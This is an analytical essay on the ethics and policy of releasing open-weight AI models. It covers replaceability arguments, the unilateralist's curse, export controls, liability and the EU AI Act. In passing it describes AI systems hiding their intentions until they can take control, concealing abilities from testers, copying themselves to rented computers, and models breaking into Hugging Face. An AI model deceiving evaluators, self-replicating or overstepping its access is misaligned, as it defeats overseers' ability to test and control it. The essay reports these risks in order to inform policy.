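Fraud and hacking with today's models mostly require a person who wants to do harm, but models that approach general intelligence could be dangerous even without such a person. A model that is good at AI research could help people build stronger and less safe successors. A model that could copy itself to rented computers and earn the money to pay for them might keep running without an owner. If a published model pursued the wrong goals, its developer couldn't correct every copy, so the loss might have no practical limit, unlike the loss of 1,000 in the example.

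Bostrom's earlier *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) dealt mainly with openly sharing code and scientific ideas, which help rivals build new models more directly than weights do. His main worry was that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If the leading developer needs six more months to make its system controllable, it can pause without losing its lead only if nobody else is about to finish. In a close race, it would also struggle to use a safe version that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Publishing weights can add to this competitive pressure, since other developers can train on a released model's outputs.

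Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. But he doubts that a world with many AI systems would be safe just because they could restrain each other. Copies of the same model may share the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them.

Bostrom's later paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without putting any back. A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. It might be a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. Bostrom thinks such an agent would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because a few people would use it even if doing so greatly harmed them. He leaves open whether any black-ball technology exists.

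He also argues that halving the number of these people might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent. A disaster might require thousands of attackers or only one, and if one is enough, halving a large group hardly helps. This is a reason not to rely on default safeguards against the worst biological risks, even if they deter most casual misuse.

As a general remedy for black balls, Bostrom examines very effective policing combined with much stronger global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. The objections to such a system are obvious, and he sets most of them aside. People who support open weights because they value freedom should take seriously the possibility that a government that can't recall a dangerous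 model will start watching everyone who could run it.

### Permanent control by a few

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving central authorities more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He thinks a military is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules. Restricting AI to approved institutions could therefore leave it with the most dangerous users. CoinGape reports that he also regards open models on consumer hardware as an important hedge against concentrated power.

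How well that hedge works depends on how a technological lead grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose one developer's AI has a capability of 110 and everyone else's has 100. If both double in a year, the lead is still 10 per cent. But if the leader's capability triples because its AI is better at improving itself, the scores become 330 and 200, and the lead is 65 per cent. An open-weight model that trails by a few months might be a useful check on the leader in the first case and almost worthless in the second. Rapid self-improvement would therefore make concentrated control more likely and open weights a weaker protection against it.

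Analysts should also count the risks of concentrated control, because counting permanent harm only from open models will tend to favour closed ones. Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access causes no irreversible loss. When he varied that loss to allow for dangers such as political capture, controlled access was the best policy in 25.8 per cent of cases at the low end of the range and 12.7 per cent at the high end.

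Buterin does not defend unlimited distribution. The criticism he found most compelling was that very capable AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences he wants can be built. If liability rules were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need a weekly authorisation signed by major international bodies to keep working, but consumer devices would be exempt.

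Such a system would make open release less irreversible. Few people could run Kimi K3 during a pause, for example, because it needs industrial hardware. The protection would be temporary, since Buterin expects a laptop to match a supercomputer from five years earlier. Nobody has built a pause system, so a developer deciding today can't count on one.

### Greenblatt's comparison of deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, but thinks that people who worry about larger risks from AI should not campaign against it.

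Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of covid-19 at about 30 million, and thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. That gives a little over 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate of about 100,000 must come from worse pandemics or a higher probability. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

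His conclusion depends on the danger of AI taking control from humans. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. Open-weight models could reduce this danger by helping outside researchers study AI and making the public more aware of what it can do. On these figures, publication would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

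Nobody can measure an effect this small, and it could easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing small models. Another reader worried that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during the company's tests and start spreading by itself after release.

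Some of the deaths are also avoidable. Greenblatt thinks that better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the biological risk at this level of capability, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds. He would expect a company to filter the data and campaign for better screening before publishing such a model.

A developer can't use his argument as permission to publish. He declines to endorse these releases, and says a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision from an impartial, legitimate third party. His advice is about which campaigns are worth their political downsides, and a developer can withhold its own model without first winning a political fight.

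### Alexander's case for waiting until early harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also thinks a campaign against open weights would be a poor use of influence. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run. But he argues that governments are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers where waiting for even the "first foreshock" would be too late.

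A takeover by a superintelligent AI could come without warning, because the AI would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Alexander thinks hacking would give warning, because criminals would cause billions of dollars of damage and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He expects some warning of bioterrorism too, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban open weights.

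Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack while AI goes from making attacks twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective. That takes about nine doublings, or 18 months if effectiveness doubles every two months. The chance of no serious attempt in that period would be 47 per cent if attempts averaged one every two years, but only 5 per cent if they averaged two a year. These rates are invented for illustration. Alexander replies that better AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should get people's attention.

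Even a quick ban on further releases would leave the published models in circulation. Waiting for a smaller incident before acting therefore works only if the models already public by then can't cause the full disaster, even after people fine-tune them and build better tools around them. Governments would also have to recognise the incident as a warning, which is difficult when nobody has a record of what an attacker asked a privately run model.

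Early harm may not lead to quick action. Developers kept releasing new image models despite years of well-documented sexual abuse involving earlier ones. Perhaps governments would react faster to a terrorist attack.

The first attack with a contagious weapon could itself be the disaster. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a slightly more capable attacker might kill only slightly more people. But an attacker who barely succeeds in spreading a contagious disease could still start a pandemic. Alexander's approach is therefore reasonable for fraud and much ordinary hacking, where losses are likely to build up gradually, but much weaker for contagious weapons.

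### Findings that would reverse each conclusion

People on each side can say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Greenblatt proposed the thresholds for the first position below, and the others follow from the arguments for each position.

| Position | What would reverse it | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't oppose models that help amateurs make known biological weapons | The model speeds up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, can survive and copy itself unaided, or significantly speeds up research on biological weapons | Compare research teams with and without it, and test altered copies on an isolated network |
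| Wait for early harm before restricting open weights | The model can take a novice most of the way to a contagious weapon, or hides its abilities from testers | Use harmless stand-ins for the difficult laboratory steps, and compare test scores before and after fine-tuning |
| Distribute capable models widely | Attacks become cheap much faster than defenders can respond | Measure the time from a new attack method to working protection in ordinary organisations |
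| Withhold the weights | Altered copies add no serious danger, or a private developer is pulling far ahead and publication would let others keep up | Compare altered copies with public models, and track how quickly the private lead is growing |

A 1.5-fold speed-up means making a year's progress in eight months. Greenblatt wrote when open-weight models were much weaker, so a developer in late 2026 should measure the effect of its own model before relying on his conclusion.

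A developer that withholds its weights should also keep reviewing the decision. Commey suggests a review whenever a foreign developer publishes new weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy promised protections.

When the tests are inconclusive, the developer should normally keep the weights private and continue testing. The exception would be if delay could let someone gain lasting control. A developer that relies on this exception should be able to say who that is and explain how publishing this model would stop them.

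## Decide what it changes that others may release a similar model

A developer that withholds its weights may see a rival publish a similar model a few months later. Supporters of a release often use this possibility to defend it, which is known as the replaceability argument. The developer may be claiming that the harm will happen anyway, that withholding would only postpone it, or that publishing is permissible because it makes no difference. The first two claims are factual, but the third is a moral claim that could be wrong even if the developer is right about the facts.

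### Whether the harm would happen anyway

There is good evidence that somebody will usually publish a strong model. Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported.

But companies and governments change their plans. In early July, the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions with AI companies, possibly including limits on open-weight models. A few weeks later, according to Trivium China (2026), President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI despite speculation that safety concerns would end it. A developer that treated future Chinese releases as certain in early July would have been overconfident, even though it turned out to be right.

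The rival's model may also be a poor substitute. RANE described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, but AISI's tests put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of the older Opus 4.6. Someone relying on RANE's description would conclude that releasing a model as strong as Mythos would add little to what GLM-5.2 already offers, while AISI's results would lead them to conclude that it would add a lot.

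The prediction that others will release a similar model can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers would both prefer that neither publish, but each expects the other to. Both then publish, so both predictions come true. A credible promise from either not to publish might have prevented both releases.

Governments face a similar argument. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. That may well be true, and it is a good reason for American companies to keep publishing useful models. But it doesn't justify publishing models with dangerous abilities that Chinese models lack, because most of the universities and start-ups choosing between American and Chinese models don't need those abilities.

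### When a delay prevents harm

Suppose a new model would let criminals attack 30 hospitals a month until software suppliers repair the flaws it finds. The suppliers need six months with the model to repair them. A rival will publish an equivalent model in four months, whatever the developer does.

| What the developer does | Attacks start | Repairs finish | Hospitals attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
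| Publishes now | Now | Month 6 | 180 |
| Withholds the weights but gives suppliers access now | Month 4 | Month 6 | 60 |
| Withholds the weights and gives nobody access | Month 4 | Month 10 | 180 |

Waiting spares 120 hospitals only if the suppliers use the time; otherwise, criminals attack just as many hospitals four months later. A developer that keeps its model to itself during the delay may be the reason the delay achieves nothing.

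Some delays help even if nobody prepares. If an image generator leads to 100 new victims a month until a better one replaces it, publishing it four months later spares 400 people, provided the replacement comes no later. If a model adds a constant monthly risk of a pandemic, a delay likewise reduces the total risk by shortening the exposure. A delay protects nobody if attackers already have an equivalent tool, and honest users always lose some of the benefit. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so one developer usually can't expect to delay a dangerous ability for much longer than that.

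### Whether making no difference is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) noted in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that most people don't take this defence very seriously, but that it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

Glover imagined 100 villagers sitting down to lunch, each with 100 baked beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that no villager would notice the one bean he took. Glover argued that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, which he called the principle of divisibility. On this view, each bandit is as guilty as before. The principle suits harms that build up gradually, such as fraud that becomes slightly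 easier with each new model.

Glover did not apply the principle to cases where nothing happens until a total reaches a definite threshold. For example, an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. Releasing an exact duplicate of a model that is already public may be similar.

Developers often don't know how close they are to a threshold. Kagan (2011) argues that in such cases people should count the chance that their own act will trigger the harm. Suppose companies have agreed to withhold a dangerous ability, and the agreement will collapse once five of them break it. A company that thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two, three or four others have already broken it has a 1 in 5 chance of being the fifth. The expected harm of breaking the agreement is therefore a fifth of the whole loss, even though the company probably won't be the one that ends it.

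Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. In his version of the bandits, 1,000 torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of 1,000 victims, who end up in agony. In another case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and neither makes a difference because the other's bullet alone would have killed him. Two companies that publish equally dangerous models on the same day are like these shooters, but a company that publishes an inferior copy two years later is more like someone who shoots the man after he has died.

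Fairness matters too. Glover thought it worse to stop helping push a car, which makes the others push harder, than to not vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, replies that people who care about fairness object to someone who doesn't do their part even if nobody else has to do more as a result. If several companies give up customers to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a company that publishes it profits from their restraint.

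A careful company's release doesn't by itself prevent a reckless company's release, though some developers might defend publishing by saying that it is better for a careful company to do it than a reckless one. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. George would keep the keener chemist out by accepting, because there is only one job, but any number of companies can publish models. A careful company's release therefore reduces the harm only if it persuades the reckless company to hold back or draws people away from the more dangerous model, and criminals are the least likely to switch.

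If an equivalent model will reach the same people on the same day, withholding this one protects nobody. Releasing it can then be justified, because it would be odd to give up large benefits for other people just to avoid taking part. But the developer should still take precautions that require little effort, because developers who release equivalent models, like Parfit's shooters, remain responsible for what they do together.

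### The unilateralist's curse

The danger that someone will publish also gives each developer a reason to doubt its own judgment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take an action that affects the whole group, and each does so if it seems beneficial. Their estimates differ, so the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. The group therefore acts more often than it should.

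Suppose ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one releases its model. Since one release is enough to make the ability public, that outcome is about eight times as likely with ten developers as with one.

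Developers are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because they read the same research and use many of the same tests. If all ten relied on one test and followed its result, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be only 5 per cent. The middle column below assumes a 50 per cent chance that they all rely on one test and a 50 per cent chance that they all judge independently.

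| Number of developers | Independent errors | An even chance of either | One shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Shared errors make a mistaken release less likely, but if the shared test is wrong, nobody is left to object.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer about to publish something that others have held back should similarly ask what those others know. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each developer's independent verdict is right 95 per cent of the time. A developer that judges the model safe should put the chance that it is dangerous at 5 per cent. If one other developer judges it dangerous,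 the two verdicts cancel out and the chance returns to 50 per cent. If two others do, it rises to 95 per cent.

Other teams' decisions not to release a similar model are a reason for caution only if those teams found the model dangerous. Many companies keep their weights private because they sell access, so the lack of a release shows very little about safety. A published test result or a private conversation between safety teams would be much better evidence.

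### The cost of letting the most cautious decide

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. People could follow it by talking until they agree, lowering their own estimates to allow for the curse, or deferring to the group's decision. But the authors admit that many advances began with mavericks who ignored everyone else. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends mavericks more generally.

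In 1991, for example, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Strong encryption helps some criminals, but it also protects online banking and dissidents' messages. If Zimmermann had waited for the most cautious official to agree, he might have waited years.

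The unilateralist's curse also applies when any developer can veto a release. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one will block it about 40 per cent of the time. Blocking a safe model is usually easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one, but people go without the model's benefits in the meantime.

The group could instead allow publication once three of the ten teams judge the model safe. The chance that three or more wrongly approve a dangerous model is about 1 per cent, and the group would almost never block a safe one. Most of this improvement disappears if the teams make the same mistakes. If all ten use the same faulty test, they will all approve the same dangerous model, so their vote is little more reliable than one team's judgment.

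### What developers could agree on

Common tests would let developers compare their results, and a test that every company runs is harder for one of them to skip unnoticed. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would partly achieve this. But the companies should also pay several teams to attack each model using their own methods, because if they relied entirely on the common test, they would all miss the same problems.

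Tests don't help much if each company can decide afterwards which score is too high. A shared threshold would settle this in advance, for example by ruling out open release for any model that helps novices make a contagious weapon, even if it does so only after someone has altered its weights. The companies could also agree to wait a set period between giving selected defenders access to a model and releasing it openly. Google's Project Zero does something similar in computer security, normally giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

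Anyone could see that a company had broken an agreed delay, because the download would be public. Checking whether the company had tested the model honestly would be harder. Competition authorities might also object to rival companies agreeing to hold back products, which is a good reason for a government or independent body to run the scheme.

In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to stop publishing certain results on splitting uranium because they could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. That one refusal was enough to end the informal arrangement, and American physicists who had been withholding their own results published them too. In 1940, American scientists set up a committee that worked with journals, which controlled publication, to keep sensitive papers out of print.

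### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from competing companies and countries already agree on some of the research that coordination would need. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

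They describe managing the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest. Their priorities include retraining a model for harm before release to see what it could do, filtering its training data, and finding ways to trace harmful models after release. They also say coalitions can usually address AI risks better than individual companies or countries.

The document sets research priorities and describes itself as "not a policy document". It does not commit any company to a threshold or a delay, so a developer can't cite it as proof that rivals will hold back. But the developer can use these priorities to choose tests that its rivals' researchers would find hard to dismiss.

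### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export freely. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced the proposal in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) and invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from that day until the final list takes effect.

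The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that models with at least 2 trillion parameters could also need a licence. Kimi K3 is above that size.

Open release gets much lighter treatment than these limits suggest. The commerce ministry told reporters that companies publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, so in practice they could export as soon as they filed. The rules would not apply to technology that is already public. They also would not cover access to a restricted model through an API or website, but would cover deploying that model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

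For safety, this is partly backwards. A company could need a full licence to install a model for one foreign customer, whom it could monitor, but only an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone. The ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and supporting open-source development, and here it seems to have favoured the second. The ban on malicious-code technology may still cover a specialised hacking model, since automatic licences presumably don't apply to banned exports.

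Companies kept releasing models after the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot and Tencent both published large models on 4 November. For now, a developer elsewhere should expect Chinese companies to keep publishing models, though registration gives Beijing advance notice that it could later use to delay a release.

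### What American export controls can reach

The US government can stop an American company from publishing a model if it acts before the release. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted even hosted access. But once the weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. American export rules also generally exempt published technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not published ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

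The US government can still pressure the companies that host a Chinese model or supply the chips to run it. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions over Chinese open models "on the table". Sanctions might lead an American hosting company to remove Kimi K3, but they could not delete a criminal's copy or stop someone from running it on rented machines in another country. They would also take the model away from American researchers and hospitals, which are more likely than criminals to obey.

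Tech Policy Press published a more moderate proposal in August 2026. It opposes a ban on open models but would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A country can enforce such a duty on its own companies without waiting for a treaty, but would find it harder to enforce on a foreign developer that does no business there.

Chan reports that the two governments have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system could help them respond to an attack, but it would not require either government to consult the other before a release.

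### What one developer should do without an agreement

The absence of an agreement doesn't free a developer from all responsibility. It should first write down what it expects rivals to publish and when, with a probability, and let outside experts challenge the forecast. It should do this before its marketing department chooses a launch date, because a forecast made afterwards deserves little trust. If the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of an equivalent release within six months, it should also plan for the 40 per cent chance that there won't be one.

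The developer should also ask others with similar models what they found, and share its results without publishing instructions for attackers. If several careful teams think the model is dangerous, the developer needs to explain what they missed before releasing it. But it shouldn't need their agreement for every release, since some will have commercial reasons to object.

A developer that says it would hold back its model if its rivals did the same should make that offer publicly, with a date and a threshold. It loses little if the rivals refuse. If it won't make the offer, its rivals' plans are probably not its real reason for releasing the model.

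While it waits, the developer should help defenders prepare for both the rival's release and its own. If it then decides to publish, it should first remove any dangerous ability that the rival's model lacks, because otherwise it would be using the release of a less dangerous model to justify releasing a more dangerous one.

A refusal to publish can also influence other people. Glover argued that acts of moral independence make it easier for others to resist social pressure, so an act that seems to make no difference may make some. A company that withholds a dangerous model and publishes its evidence of the danger gives employees at other companies something to cite when they ask their managers to wait. This effect is hard to predict and shouldn't outweigh a large, well-supported benefit from release, but it does count against the claim that one company's restraint is always pointless.

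## Settle who answers for harm after release

If a thief uses an altered copy of an open-weight model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the thief is to blame. The developer may be to blame as well, because one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's. If a caretaker leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, both are at fault. Victims also need to know who will compensate them, since the person who harmed them is often penniless, abroad or unknown.

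### Causing, enabling and complicity

A developer causes harm directly when its own system does damage that no outsider chose, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It enables harm when it supplies something that another person chooses to misuse. Complicity is blameworthy involvement in someone else's wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat it as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the wrong was, how much the contribution mattered, what the contributor knew or should have known, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

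Someone who fine-tunes an image model to depict one particular woman naked, and posts it for others to use, is complicit on every count. The company that made the original model did not share that purpose and had never heard of her. But it should have known people would do this, because people had already done it with earlier models.

Developers usually know that some users will be criminals without knowing which ones. If 400,000 people download a model and one in 10,000 of them is a criminal, the developer has given it to about 40 criminals. Criminal courts generally require more specific knowledge than this to convict someone as an accomplice, but it is enough to give the developer a moral duty to take precautions.

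### When a later choice is no excuse

Developers can reply that they aren't responsible for harm that someone else freely chose to cause with their model. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). British judges applied it in 2007, when they held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult had not caused that adult's death, because the adult had freely chosen to inject it. Without a principle like this, a chemistry teacher would be responsible for every poisoning by a former pupil.

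But unlike a victim of fraud, the man who died had chosen the risk himself. Courts are also less forgiving when the first act was careless because of the risk that someone would make the later choice. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because anyone should have expected the contest to lead to reckless driving. Similarly, a developer can't use criminals' misuse of a model as an excuse if that misuse was the main objection to releasing it.

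The excuse is weakest when the developer foresaw the misuse, it was likely, and preventing it would have been cheap. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put these conditions into a formula, on which a person is careless if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution works only some of the time, only the harm it prevents counts as its benefit.

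Suppose people would use an image model to make sexual pictures of 300 people, and a court values each person's injury at $20,000, or $6 million in all. Filtering sexual images out of the training data would cost $500,000 and prevent half of this harm, worth $3 million, so a developer that skips it is careless. Training the finished model to refuse such requests would also cost $500,000, but most offenders would remove the refusals. If this training prevented only 5 per cent of the harm, worth $300,000, the formula would not require it. A developer therefore has to look for a safeguard that lasts, or consider not publishing, because one that is easy to remove doesn't meet its duty.

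People who believe in rights will reject the formula because it puts a price on a child's injury, but they can still agree that failing to take a cheap and effective precaution is inexcusable. A user's later choice to misuse a model excuses the developer more when the misuse was improbable or when preventing it would have destroyed most of the model's value. For example, the developer of a translation model bears little responsibility if a spy uses it to read stolen letters.

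### Biology papers, guns and hacking tools

In 2011 two research teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details but changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. A published method is permanent, like published weights. But a reader needs laboratory skill to use it, whereas a capable model can answer questions when the experiment goes wrong. An editor can also cut the dangerous paragraphs from a paper more easily than a developer can remove one ability from a model.

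A gun dealer can refuse a customer who fails a background check, but a developer that publishes weights can't screen the people who use them. Weights, unlike guns, can also be easily copied. Both differences make the developer's position harder to defend. But guns are designed to wound, and most people use language models for harmless work. American law is a poor moral guide because a 2005 statute protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided traffickers, finding that general knowledge that some dealers sold to criminals was not enough to support it. A developer of open weights could make a similar defence.

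Security tools are the closest comparison. Metasploit, first released in 2003, packages known attacks so that companies can test their own systems, but criminals use it too. Publishing it is defensible largely because most of the flaws it exploits already have patches. A near-general model may find flaws that nobody has patched, and it may also help people make poisons. The comparison supports publishing a model only to the extent that defenders can already fix the weaknesses it helps attackers exploit.

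### Dividing the duties

The party that can most easily prevent a harm should normally have the duty to prevent it. With open-weight AI, that party changes as the model spreads. Tse and colleagues argue that companies which adapt, host or deploy a model need their own internal controls, because the developer's controls don't transfer with the weights.

| Who | What they control | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
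| Original developer | The training data, the tests and the decision to publish | Remove dangerous abilities where practical, test altered copies and disclose the results |
| Person who alters the model | The alteration and where they post it | Check what it did to the safeguards, and don't publish versions made for abuse |
| Site that hosts the weights | What it lists and removes | Keep the origin and licence attached, and act quickly on victims' reports |
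| Company that deploys the model | Its users, filters and logs | Watch for abuse, close accounts and report serious incidents |
| Misuser | The harmful act | Accept punishment and compensate the victim |

A volunteer who runs a small download site can't do as much as a company that sells access to millions of people. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already makes a similar distinction for software, giving organisations that host and support free software lighter duties than manufacturers (copy published by Springlex, 2024).

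Dividing duties also lets each party blame the others. Tse and colleagues admit that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Their co-author Z.ai is one of the companies that might have to pay. One remedy is joint liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any party at fault, and that party then has to recover the others' shares. This spares the victim from suing several defendants in different countries, but it can be harsh on the party that is easiest to find.

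### Tracing harm to an altered copy

An investigator who has a fake picture or a malicious program must work out which model produced it, who altered that model and who used it. The developer has no record of the request. Some developers build a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, into what a model writes or draws, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model. Other methods compare the weights of two models to check whether one was derived from the other. For these, the investigator needs a copy of the offender's weights, which may be on a private computer, and Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods with some effort.

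Even tracing the harm to a particular model may not show that its release made a difference, since the offender might have used another public model. In a 1980 case, women sued over a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier, and most could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

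If three developers' image models had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of downloads, this approach would make the developers pay $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 for a $100,000 injury. But the drug companies had all sold essentially the same product, whereas image models differ. A developer that had filtered its training data would pay as much per download as one that had done nothing. It would be fairer to weight the shares by how readily an altered copy of each model produces the abuse, which testers can measure.

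### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates what companies do but does not compensate victims. As amended, it covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It can therefore apply to a company in Beijing that offers its model as a free download.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and details of its architecture and use, and must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use,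 modify and distribute it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the licence must also involve no monetisation. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test because it requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open-source licence is not enough reason to excuse them. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on nearly that many, so the exemption probably does not cover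 most near-general models.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. Protecting a model against theft does little once anyone can download its weights.

People who alter a model mostly don't have these duties. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Even if Kimi K3 took only 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, that threshold would be about 17,500 times the computation needed to fine-tune it on 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. The rule protects small businesses from heavy paperwork. It also means that someone who removes a model's safeguards will almost never count as its provider, although other laws may still apply to them.

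The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

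### A ban that covers foreseeable misuse

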